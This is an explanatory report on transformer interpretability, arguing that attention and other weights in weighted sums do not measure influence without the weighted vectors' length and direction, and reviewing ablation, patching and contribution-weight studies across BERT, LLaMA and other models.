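# When interpretability metrics read weights as influence and leave out what is being weighted

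## Why is a weight in a weighted sum not a measure of influence?

To explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output, interpretability researchers examine numbers that the network computes along the way. Many of these numbers are weights. The network multiplies each of several items by its own weight and adds up the results. (Engineers also call a network's trained parameters "weights", but here the word means only the multiplier in such a sum.) Weights are easy to record and display, so researchers often present them as a picture of what caused the output, such as which word a language model relied on. Some safety audits of AI systems rely on these pictures.

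In symbols the operation is

y = Σ wᵢvᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of item i and vᵢ is the weighted quantity. The weighted quantity is usually a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. The weight fixes how much of vᵢ enters the sum and carries no information about what vᵢ is. A large share of almost nothing is still almost nothing.

### Where the sum appears

Attention is the best-known case. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back. An attention head moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by a trained matrix to get a value vector, sums the value vectors weighted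 by attention, and passes the sum through a second matrix into the residual stream. The attention weights come from a different calculation, in which a function called softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The choice of tokens to draw on is therefore, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "completely separable" from what the head moves. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) folded the second matrix into the value vectors, which gives the head's output exactly the form Σ wᵢvᵢ.

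A gate is a number that scales one signal before it joins another, often as g·a + (1 − g)·b with g between 0 and 1. Learned mixing coefficients also scale signals, but they aren't limited to that range. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) reports experiments with learned coefficients for a blend of two value vectors, the ordinary one and one that holds only the original token, without context. In several layers, training drove the ordinary vector's coefficient toward 0, and in the final layer the context-free vector's coefficient exceeded 10 in magnitude. A coefficient of exactly 0 removes its term whatever the vector is, but a coefficient of 10 doesn't show how much its term contributes unless the vector's length is also known.

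In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, write the layer's output as Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) is the routing weight and Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for the token's vector x. In OLMoE, one of the models they tested, each layer has 64 experts and runs 8 per token. An expert's output changes with the token, so the same routing weight can multiply a long vector for one token and a short one for the next.

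Gradients also fit this pattern, though less obviously. A gradient gives a slope for each input, which is how fast the output changes as that input changes. For small changes, the output changes by roughly Σ gᵢ·Δxᵢ, where the slope gᵢ is the weight and the input change Δxᵢ is the weighted quantity. This sum is only an approximation near the current input, whereas the sums for attention, gates and routers are exact. A saliency map, which scores parts of the input by their supposed importance, can show the slopes and leave out the input changes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects to gradient methods because the gradient measures sensitivity and ignores the impact of the input vector itself. If zero is the point of comparison, a feature that is already at zero contributes nothing, however steep its slope.

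### Contribution and influence

An item's contribution is the product wᵢvᵢ, the term that enters the sum, which can be calculated from recorded numbers. Its influence is how much the model's output changes in an experiment where someone removes or replaces the item.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such claims on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, the middle one whether changing A changes B, and the top one whether, for this particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above. Their running example is a layer whose activations (the values it computes for a given input) predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or earlier layers may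 encode some other concept that causes both the activations and the refusal. A recorded weight is also an observation, so it does not establish that "the model answered this way because of this word", which is a top-rung claim about what would have happened if the word had been different.

Researchers test such claims mainly by ablation, or removing a component. They overwrite it with zeros or with its average over a dataset, or they delete an item and rescale the remaining weights. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero is not a special activation value in the network.

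Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) uses an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Patching doesn't test the effect of what the two prompts share, such as being in English, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise choosing the pair with this in mind. An item's influence therefore depends on what replaces it.

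### A worked example

Suppose three items have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and vectors (0.1, 0.1), (3, 0) and (−4, 2). The output score is the first coordinate of the weighted sum, which is 0.07 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.27. We then set each item's vector to zero in turn, keeping the weights fixed.

| Item | Weight | Vector | Contribution to score | Score with the item zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.07 | 0.20 |
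| 2 | 0.2 | (3, 0) | +0.60 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (−4, 2) | −0.40 | 0.67 |

The items rank 1, 2, 3 by weight but 2, 3, 1 by their effect on the score in the experiment. Item 1 has 70% of the weight but affects the score least. Item 3 contributes negatively, so removing it more than doubles the score, which can't be predicted from the weights alone.

Trained models have items like these. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, looked at the language model GPT-2 and found many tokens that receive little attention but have long value vectors. By their arithmetic, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 gives 2.0, twice what a token of length 1 could add if it had all the attention. The opposite case, heavy weight on a nearly empty item, turns up at the start of the text. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B the first token gets on average 0.708 of the attention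 but accounts for only 0.142 of the layer's output, according to Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, whose score multiplies attention by the relative length and the alignment of the value vector. (Their table prints identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying slip.)

Four different omissions can lead a reader of weights astray, and a correction for one does not repair the others.

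The simplest reason is that the vectors being weighted can differ in length. Item 3's vector is about 32 times as long as item 1's, so it is still longer after weighting, even though its weight is only a seventh as large.

An item's influence also depends on the direction of its vector. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector gives 0.10, 0.60 and 0.45, which ranks the items correctly here but wrongly suggests that item 3 supports the output. The effect of direction depends on how the output is computed from the sum. If the score were the second coordinate of the sum, the contributions would be 0.07, 0 and 0.20, and item 2 would drop from first place to last even though its weight and vector stayed the same.

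An item's effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with the sum. Suppose a later layer outputs "yes" whenever the score is above zero. Zeroing item 1 or item 3 then leaves the answer unchanged, and only zeroing item 2 flips it. Later layers can also erase what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that clear the residual stream by adding the negative of what is already there. For this reason, when Engmann and colleagues ablated an expert, they measured both how far the residual stream moved and how much worse the model predicted the next token. The movement grew steeply with depth in both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, but the damage to predictions was concentrated in the late layers only in OLMoE. A large change to the residual stream therefore need not have a large effect on the output.

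The last of the four is averaging over many inputs. Suppose an item has a constant weight of 0.5 and its relevant coordinate is +2 on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half. Its average contribution is zero, but zeroing it moves the score by one point every time. An average can also mislead in the other direction, when a component that is active across a body of text does little at the word in question. Engmann and colleagues computed four statistics per expert over a text collection, including how often the router picked the expert and its mean routing weight when picked. None reliably predicted which expert's removal would do more damage at a single token, in any of three models.

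### Two kinds of removal

Zeroing an item leaves its weight in place, whereas deleting it means rescaling the other weights so that they again sum to one. Deleting item 1 changes the weights 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.667 and 0.333, and the score rises by 0.40 to 2.00 − 1.33 = 0.67. Zeroing item 1 lowered the score by only 0.07, but the item held 70% of the weight, so deleting it multiplies every other contribution by 3.3.

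Zeroing item i changes the sum by −wᵢvᵢ, so zeroing an empty item has no effect. Deleting the item and rescaling the other weights changes the sum by (y − vᵢ)·wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ). This change depends on how far the item lies from the weighted average of all the items, and a large weight magnifies that distance. Zeroing therefore measures how much the item added, while deletion measures how the sum would differ if its weight had gone to the other items. Both are reasonable things to measure, but for a heavily weighted, nearly empty item, zeroing shows almost no effect and deletion shows a large one.

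Published methods differ in whether they remove a token's content or its attention weight. Value Zeroing, the method in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, sets one token's value vector to zero and keeps the attention weights intact. The paper explains that removing the token from the layer's input would also change the attention distribution, so the comparison would no longer isolate the token's content. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) instead sets the score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that weight zero and raises the remaining ones. Blocking the last position of a factual prompt from attending to the words that name its subject, across a window of middle-to-upper layers, reduced the probability of the model's original, correct answer by up to 60%. That drop combines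 the loss of the subject's content with the effect of the extra weight on the other positions.

Large weights commonly fall on tokens that carry little content. Such a token, often the first, is called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) notes that adding an extra 1 to the denominator of softmax amounts to adding a token whose value vector is all zeros. With three equal scores of 0, ordinary softmax gives each token a third of the weight. The variant gives each a quarter, and the remaining quarter goes to the empty token, where its only effect is to make the other contributions smaller. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) links real sinks to the requirement that weights sum to one. With a form of attention that drops this requirement, sinks did not emerge in models of up to a billion parameters. If sinks do exist to hold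 surplus weight, a test that zeroes their value vectors but leaves the weights unchanged will not detect that function.

### When weights alone are enough

Weights rank contributions correctly when the vectors are similar in size and in alignment with the direction the output depends on, because each contribution is then the weight times roughly the same constant. Cunningham and Muça Cirone say that weight-based analysis implicitly assumes nearly the same condition. Even when it holds, later layers and averaging can make a vector's influence differ from its contribution.

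Measurements so far give little support for reading weights as influence. In BERT, an early transformer language model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the lengths of the transformed vectors typically vary by about 22% around their mean, but in the head with the widest spread the longest vector was some 13 times the length of the shortest. For the separator token that BERT places between passages, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heaviest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. Alignment appears to be a bigger problem than length. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosine between value vectors and the layer's output averaged about 0.012, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

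Designers can remove the problem of size by scaling every value vector to the same length before the sum. Bricken and Pehlevan trained two GPT-2 models, one with this scaling and one without, and the two trained almost equally well. They recommend the scaling whenever someone intends to interpret the attention weights. It doesn't remove the problem of direction, since two vectors of the same length can still point in opposite directions and cancel.

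## Do attention weights show which words a transformer used?

The argument over attention weights began in 2019 and at first concerned only the weights, which were usually shown as a heat map, with each word of a text shaded by its weight. Most of the models in the first papers were recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries a running state. None of the models were transformers, but the attention layer computes the same kind of weighted sum as a transformer's attention head, so the argument soon extended to transformers.

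### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and a different set of weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on models for classifying texts (film reviews, news stories, hospital discharge notes), answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each model, an encoder turns every word into a vector hₜ that also reflects the surrounding words. Attention takes a weighted sum of these vectors, Σ αₜhₜ, where αₜ is the attention weight on word t, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction.

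They computed the gradient for each word, keeping the attention weights fixed, and the change in the output when they left the word out. They then ranked the words by attention and by each of these measures, and correlated the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, attention correlated at 0.37 with the gradients and at about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, no correlation was above 0.14. The gradients and the leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words add noise to such correlations, but noise should have lowered the agreement between the gradients and the leave-one-out scores just as much.

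Next they changed the weights but kept the vectors fixed. Many texts had one word with a large weight, yet randomly shuffling the weights barely changed the output. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Diagnosing diabetes from discharge notes was an exception. A few words probably determine the positive cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction a great deal.

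The weights can matter little when the encoder spreads the same information over all the word vectors. The score is θ·Σαₜhₜ = Σαₜ(θ·hₜ), where θ is the output layer's vector. If the encoder has spread a review's negative tone so that θ·hₜ is nearly the same for every word, any weights that sum to one give nearly the same score. Jain and Wallace also suspected the encoder. When they replaced it with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

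### Removing what the weights highlight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, without considering the original words. They deleted an item, rescaled the remaining weights and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In their main models, the items are sentences, usually ten or fewer per text.

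Deleting the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the output more than deleting a random one in the vast majority of cases, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect influence. But it flipped the decision in only 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5% for the random sentence. Repetition may partly explain why so few decisions flipped. A question about sports, for example, can contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

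They therefore deleted items from the top of the ranking downward until the decision changed, and compared attention with other rankings. The fewer deletions a ranking needs, the better it is. Another ranking ordered the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts where this ranking needed fewer deletions than attention was at least 1.6 times the number where attention needed fewer.

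In a sum Σ wᵢvᵢ, raising wᵢ slightly adds a little more of vᵢ, so the gradient depends on how long vᵢ is and how well it lines up with the decision, but not on the size of wᵢ. Ranking items by the gradient, which reflects vᵢ but not wᵢ, thus beat ranking them by weight alone. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, which estimates the item's contribution to the decision, often did slightly better still.

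The encoder mattered here too. In recurrent models that attended over hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to delete a large part of the text to change the model's decision. In models without an encoder, deleting a small part was usually enough, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better. They tested only text classifiers and only the last attention layer, so the results don't apply directly to transformers, which have many heads in many layers.

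### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a heat map is one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute it. Alternatives were also bound to exist, because the average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the model reduces 179 weighted items to a single number. In a working model, a trained component computes the weights. Jain and Wallace had instead set them freely for each text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them.

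In the simplest of their four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with equal weights on every word. On news stories, its F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1) was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for ordinary attention. On diabetes notes, it was 0.706, compared with 0.775. They set the news datasets aside, arguing that attention can't be the explanation where the model doesn't need it. That is fair if the question is whether attention can ever be an explanation, but a heat map from the news model would still mislead anyone who looked at it.

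They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without deliberate changes. The weights were stable for short sentences from film reviews. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights no longer looked extreme. This weakens Jain and Wallace's case against attention, though weights that change with the random starting point are hardly a good explanation.

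Next they moved the trained attention weights into a simpler model that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the transferred weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. So the weights hold information about which words matter for the task. But the original model may not have relied on those words to the same degree, since the test only measured how useful the weights were to the second model.

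For the last test they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. On all four remaining datasets they got models with very different attention and F1 scores as good as before. Such models were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested, and on three of the four datasets their weights were poorer guides for the simpler model. On film reviews, weights from a strongly altered model gave 0.700, well below equal weights. But the models exist. (Retraining changes the vectors along with the weights, so a new set of weights can end up producing much the same contributions.)

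The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a source of plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader but may not match the computation. They wrote that their results should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in it. Their transplanted weights are evidence against the claim that attention is meaningless. But Jain and Wallace were right on the narrower question of influence, because a heat map alone doesn't establish that the highlighted words produced the prediction.

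### Measuring the vectors

In these experiments the weighted vectors came in only indirectly. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them, and did so in transformers. An attention head's output at position i is

yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)) W^O, with v(x) = xW^V + b^V

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, v(xⱼ) is its value vector, and W^V, b^V and W^O are trained parameters. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

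yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW^V + b^V) W^O.

They measure how much token j adds by the length of its term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. Because attention weights are never negative, this equals the weight times the length of the transformed vector. The measure leaves out the vector's direction.

They applied the measure to all 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The heads gave high weights to punctuation, the separator token and the special token at the start of the text, but these tokens generally contributed little when measured by the length of their weighted vectors. Weight and the length of the vector before weighting had a strong negative correlation for the separator, a weaker one for the starting token (−0.34) and for commas and periods (−0.25), and almost none for everything else (−0.06). For ordinary words, then, a vector's length can hardly be predicted from its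 weight.

Common words also have short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and its vector's length. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. When they excluded special tokens, commas and periods, the two correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so the weights do favour rarer words a little. Even so, BERT plays down common words mainly through the length of their vectors, and a map of the weights would largely leave out this effect.

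These measurements also explain an older puzzle. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reported that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator, a token with no content of its own. Yet from layer 5 upward, the gradient of BERT's prediction error with respect to those weights was very small, which indicated that attending more or less to the separator would hardly change the predictions. The paper speculated that a head attends to the separator as a way of doing nothing when its usual function doesn't apply.

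Short vectors would make the gradient small. If the separator's transformed vector has length 0.1, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the head's output by only 0.01. However, the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, whereas in a running model any attention taken from the separator goes to other tokens. A small gradient therefore shows that the separator adds little, but not that BERT could do without it.

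### Word alignment in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure against a reference alignment. In a German-to-English translation system, they paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the largest weighted vector. They did this both when the system produces the English word and one step later, when that word becomes part of the input. The table gives alignment error rates, averaged over five training runs, and lower is better.

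| Moment of the reading | Layers | By weight | By length of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the word | Mean of all | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Producing the word | Best one | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Taking the word in | Mean of all | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Taking the word in | Best one | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Including the vectors lowered the error by 5 to 8 points in every comparison. The best result, 25.0, falls between those of two dedicated word-alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). Part of the gain came from the end-of-sentence token, which, like BERT's separator, tends to have a large weight but a short vector. Choosing the right decoding step mattered more. With the weights alone, it cut the best layer's error by about 18 points, so the missing vectors only partly explain earlier reports of noisy alignments. The error rate measures agreement with reference word pairings, and a system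 could in principle translate well by relying on words that a linguist would not pair.

### Adding layers and the residual stream

The points above concern the weighted sum within one layer. In later layers, the vector at each position already mixes information from many tokens, so the attention weight on the fifth position doesn't measure attention to the fifth word alone.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention weights back to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to a position in a later layer, then adds up the results. For example, a path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. To account for the residual stream, they assumed that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector. Their second method, attention flow, treats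 the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that can pass from a position back to each word.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For comparison, they replaced each word with a token for unknown words and measured the change in the predicted probability. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. On a pretrained sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead. There the advantage of rollout and flow almost vanished, and no method got above 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised the evaluation for lacking a benchmark independent of the network and for comparing the new scores only with raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in models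 where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most current language models, both methods are biased toward early tokens unless corrected.

Rollout follows the weights through more layers but still leaves out the vectors, and its half-and-half assumption was a guess. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the proportion instead. They split each position's new vector into a part from other tokens and a part from the position's own old vector, then divided the length of the first part by the sum of both lengths. They also included layer normalisation, which rescales the vector after the two parts are added.

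| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the old vector assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, transformed vectors and the actual old vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When the whole attention block is measured, less than a fifth of what is at a position comes from other tokens, whereas attention weights alone would put the share at nearly all of it. The difference arises because the vector already at the position is much longer than what attention adds to it, and in these models normalisation shrinks attention's part a little further. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers could remove or flatten the attention patterns of many heads with little loss.

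Other tokens can contribute a small share of a vector's length and still supply all the information that matters. BERT learns by filling in masked words, and at a masked position, the only information the starting vector has about the hidden word is its position in the text, so the rest has to come from other tokens. Yet their share at masked positions was only 19 to 30% per layer in the middle and upper layers, compared with 15 to 20% overall.

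Normalisation also divides every term by a number computed from the whole sum. The terms still add up exactly to the output, but removing one would change the divisor and therefore all the others. So the calculation gives each term's contribution, but measuring its influence requires an experiment. The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward network, the second half of each layer, which transforms each position separately. *GlobEnc* (2022) extended the analysis to the whole encoder layer and aimed to score the original input tokens.

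Value Zeroing, the removal test from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, removes a word's contribution and scores how much a target word's representation changes. It compares the representations at the layer's output, after the layer's later steps have acted on the altered sum, so the effects of those steps don't have to be calculated separately. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) measures the change with cosine distance, which registers changes in the representation's direction but not its length.

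That study also rescales the scores to sum to one for each text. This makes them easy to compare but brings back a weakness of attention weights, since a token can score 0.6 in a layer where zeroing any token changes almost nothing. The scores also describe a word's representation, which the model's final answer may not depend on. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports better results than earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, but only on encoder models like BERT, and it acknowledges that no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model.

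### A transformer that learned number theory

Attention and influence also differ in recent models trained on a task with a known mathematical structure. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small two-layer transformers to classify elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, by rank. Every curve in the data had either rank 0, which means it has finitely many rational solutions, or rank 1, which means it has infinitely many. The input for each curve was a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. For most primes p, the trace is the difference between p + 1 and the number of solutions in arithmetic modulo p. The traces at composite positions can be computed from those at primes. Each of the fifty separately trained models classified about 99% of the curves correctly.

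Of the 200 first-layer heads in these models, 198 attended more to prime positions than to composite ones, a broad pattern that fits the mathematics. To find out which primes mattered, Konda used activation patching on one representative model. This copied the residual stream at one position from a rank-0 curve's run into a rank-1 curve's run and measured how far the output moved toward the rank-0 result, averaged over 200 pairs of curves. Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034 of the full gap, but received less than 0.01 of the attention in the one head for which Konda lists figures. Position 11 received 0.101, more than any other position listed, but had an effect below 0.01. Position 13 was high on both measures, with 0.095 of the attention and an effect of 0.031.

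The listed head is one of four in its layer, so other heads may give position 31 more attention, although Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 receive the most across all layers. Without the lengths of the value vectors, we also cannot tell whether a long vector at position 31 makes up for its small weight.

Patching puts position 31 far ahead of position 11, which is puzzling. Three of the five neurons that best separate the two ranks combine the primes almost exactly as the Mestre-Nagao sum does, a known formula for estimating rank that multiplies each trace by log p / p. The formula gives 11 about twice the multiplier of 31, but traces at 31 can be about 1.7 times as large, so the two positions should matter about equally. The discrepancy may be because the input is redundant. The trace at 22, for example, is the product of those at 2 and 11, so replacing position 11 alone leaves copies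 of its information in place. Position 11 has more such multiples among the first 128 numbers than position 31 does, so patching one position at a time may understate the effect of position 11.

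## What is lost when the direction of a contribution is ignored?

Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it multiplies. This gives the size of what a token adds to the sum, but not how much of it remains after the vectors are summed. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, yet a measure based on length ranks both highly. A measure that includes direction has to compare each vector with some reference, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the attention layer's output.

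### Projecting each term onto the output

At a given position, the output of an attention layer is

o = Σⱼ αⱼṽⱼ

where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j and ṽⱼ is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's second matrix. The contribution weight of token j is

cⱼ = ⟨o, αⱼṽⱼ⟩ / ‖o‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. The weighted vectors add up to o, so their dot products with o add up to ⟨o, o⟩ = ‖o‖², and dividing each by ‖o‖² gives shares that sum to one. Unlike an attention weight, a share can be negative, and it can exceed one if other tokens have negative shares.

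A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the share splits into three factors:

cⱼ = αⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, ṽⱼ)

An attention map shows only αⱼ. Multiplying αⱼ by ‖ṽⱼ‖ accounts for the vector's length, but only the cosine can make a share negative. In the three-item example from the start of the report, the output is (0.27, 0.27), with length 0.38, and the factors are as follows.

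| Item | Weight | Relative length | Cosine with output | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 7.86 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 11.71 | −0.32 | −0.37 |

Item 3's contribution is nearly as large as item 2's when measured by weight times length, but with the cosine included it is a third as large and has the opposite sign.

A layer has many heads, and a share can refer to one head's output or to the combined output of all of them. Shares of a single head's output sum to one even when that head adds almost nothing. For their tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore project the terms from all heads onto the combined output, so the shares sum to one over all heads and tokens together.

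### Do contribution weights predict the effect of removal?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran their tests on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used texts from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They scored each token by its average contribution to its own position and all later ones. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. With a good ranking, perplexity rises much more when the top tokens are zeroed than when the bottom ones are, which should have little effect.

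The four rankings compared were, from worst to best, attention weight, weight times vector length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. Dividing by the output's length helped only slightly. At any one position it rescales all tokens equally, so it changes only how much each position counts in the average. Adding the cosine, as the contribution weight does, brought the largest improvement. The order was broadly the same on both sets of texts, except that for DeepSeek-7B on web pages the attention ranking behaved differently when only a few top tokens were missing.

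They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens while LLaMA-3.1-8B answered exam questions (MMLU), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and pronoun puzzles (Winogrande). The model stayed accurate at higher removal rates when they ranked tokens by contribution weight. The advantage shrank when they ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of layer by layer, but it remained in most conditions.

Because the ranking uses absolute values, a token that strongly opposes the output ranks as high as one that strongly supports it. The tests are good evidence that alignment matters, since tokens at right angles to the output rank lower. But the tests don't measure whether the sign predicts which way an answer will move.

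The main tests also never removed attention sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempted every token whose cosine similarity to the special start-of-text token was above 0.95, because deleting such tokens hurts the attention-based rankings disproportionately and they wanted to measure the importance of meaningful words. When they lifted the exemption in an appendix, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those with the largest contribution weights degraded them gradually.

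They conclude that attention wrongly identifies sinks as the most critical tokens. But their main test scores a ranking as better if removing its top tokens does more damage, and attention does better here by that rule. A token has a large influence if removing it badly damages the model, even if the token means little. Contribution weights understate that influence. In an example from the same appendix, Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks, most of the measures ranked some of them as unimportant, and the model deteriorated early when the "unimportant" tokens were removed. So the advantage of contribution weights holds for ordinary words.

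### How much of a contribution does attention explain?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how well each factor, or product of factors, predicts the contribution weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The table gives R² on web pages, which is the proportion of the variance that a straight-line fit explains.

| Factors in the fit | First token | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
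| Attention × length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For tokens after the first, attention alone explains less than half of the variance. Adding length raises the figure to 0.579, and adding the cosine instead raises it to 0.834. The results on maths problems were almost the same (0.455, 0.587 and 0.863). If only one factor is added to the attention weight for these tokens, direction is therefore a better choice than length.

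When the first token is included, length becomes the more useful addition, at 0.489 against 0.305. The first token combines a very large weight with a short vector, so a fit that leaves out length badly overestimates its contribution. Within the first token's column, attention explains only 8% of the variance, and the contribution depends almost entirely on the vector.

Attention weights are also poor predictors of the missing factors. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation was −0.29 with relative length and 0.15 with the size of the cosine. Accounting for direction also narrows the set of tokens that matter. Excluding the first token, the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how widely it is spread) was 2.61 for attention, 2.58 for attention times length and 2.27 for contribution weights. If these entropies use natural logarithms, the drop from 2.61 to 2.27 is roughly equivalent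 to going from 14 equally important tokens to 10.

All of these figures describe contribution weights, which are defined as the product of the three factors. They show how much of that product an attention map leaves out, but only the removal tests connect the product to the model's behaviour.

### Are attention sinks passive or active?

Researchers have two explanations for the heavy attention on the first token. The older one is that a sink passively stores spare attention. The sink's value vector is very short, so a head that puts most of its weight there has an output near zero and is effectively switched off. This explanation fits the findings on BERT's separator and the absence of sinks in models whose attention weights didn't have to sum to one.

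LLaMA-3.1-8B depends on the value vector of its first token, which would hardly matter if sinks only stored attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this by shrinking the vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30, using 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter.

They propose that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens. The first token's value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with other tokens' value vectors, which had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. If the other tokens' vectors had equal lengths and exactly these cosines, averaging them would largely cancel their differences and leave their shared direction. The cosine between the average and the sink's vector would then approach −0.45 as more tokens were included. A head that spreads small weights over many irrelevant tokens would therefore still push the output in the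 shared direction, and the sink's vector would reduce that push.

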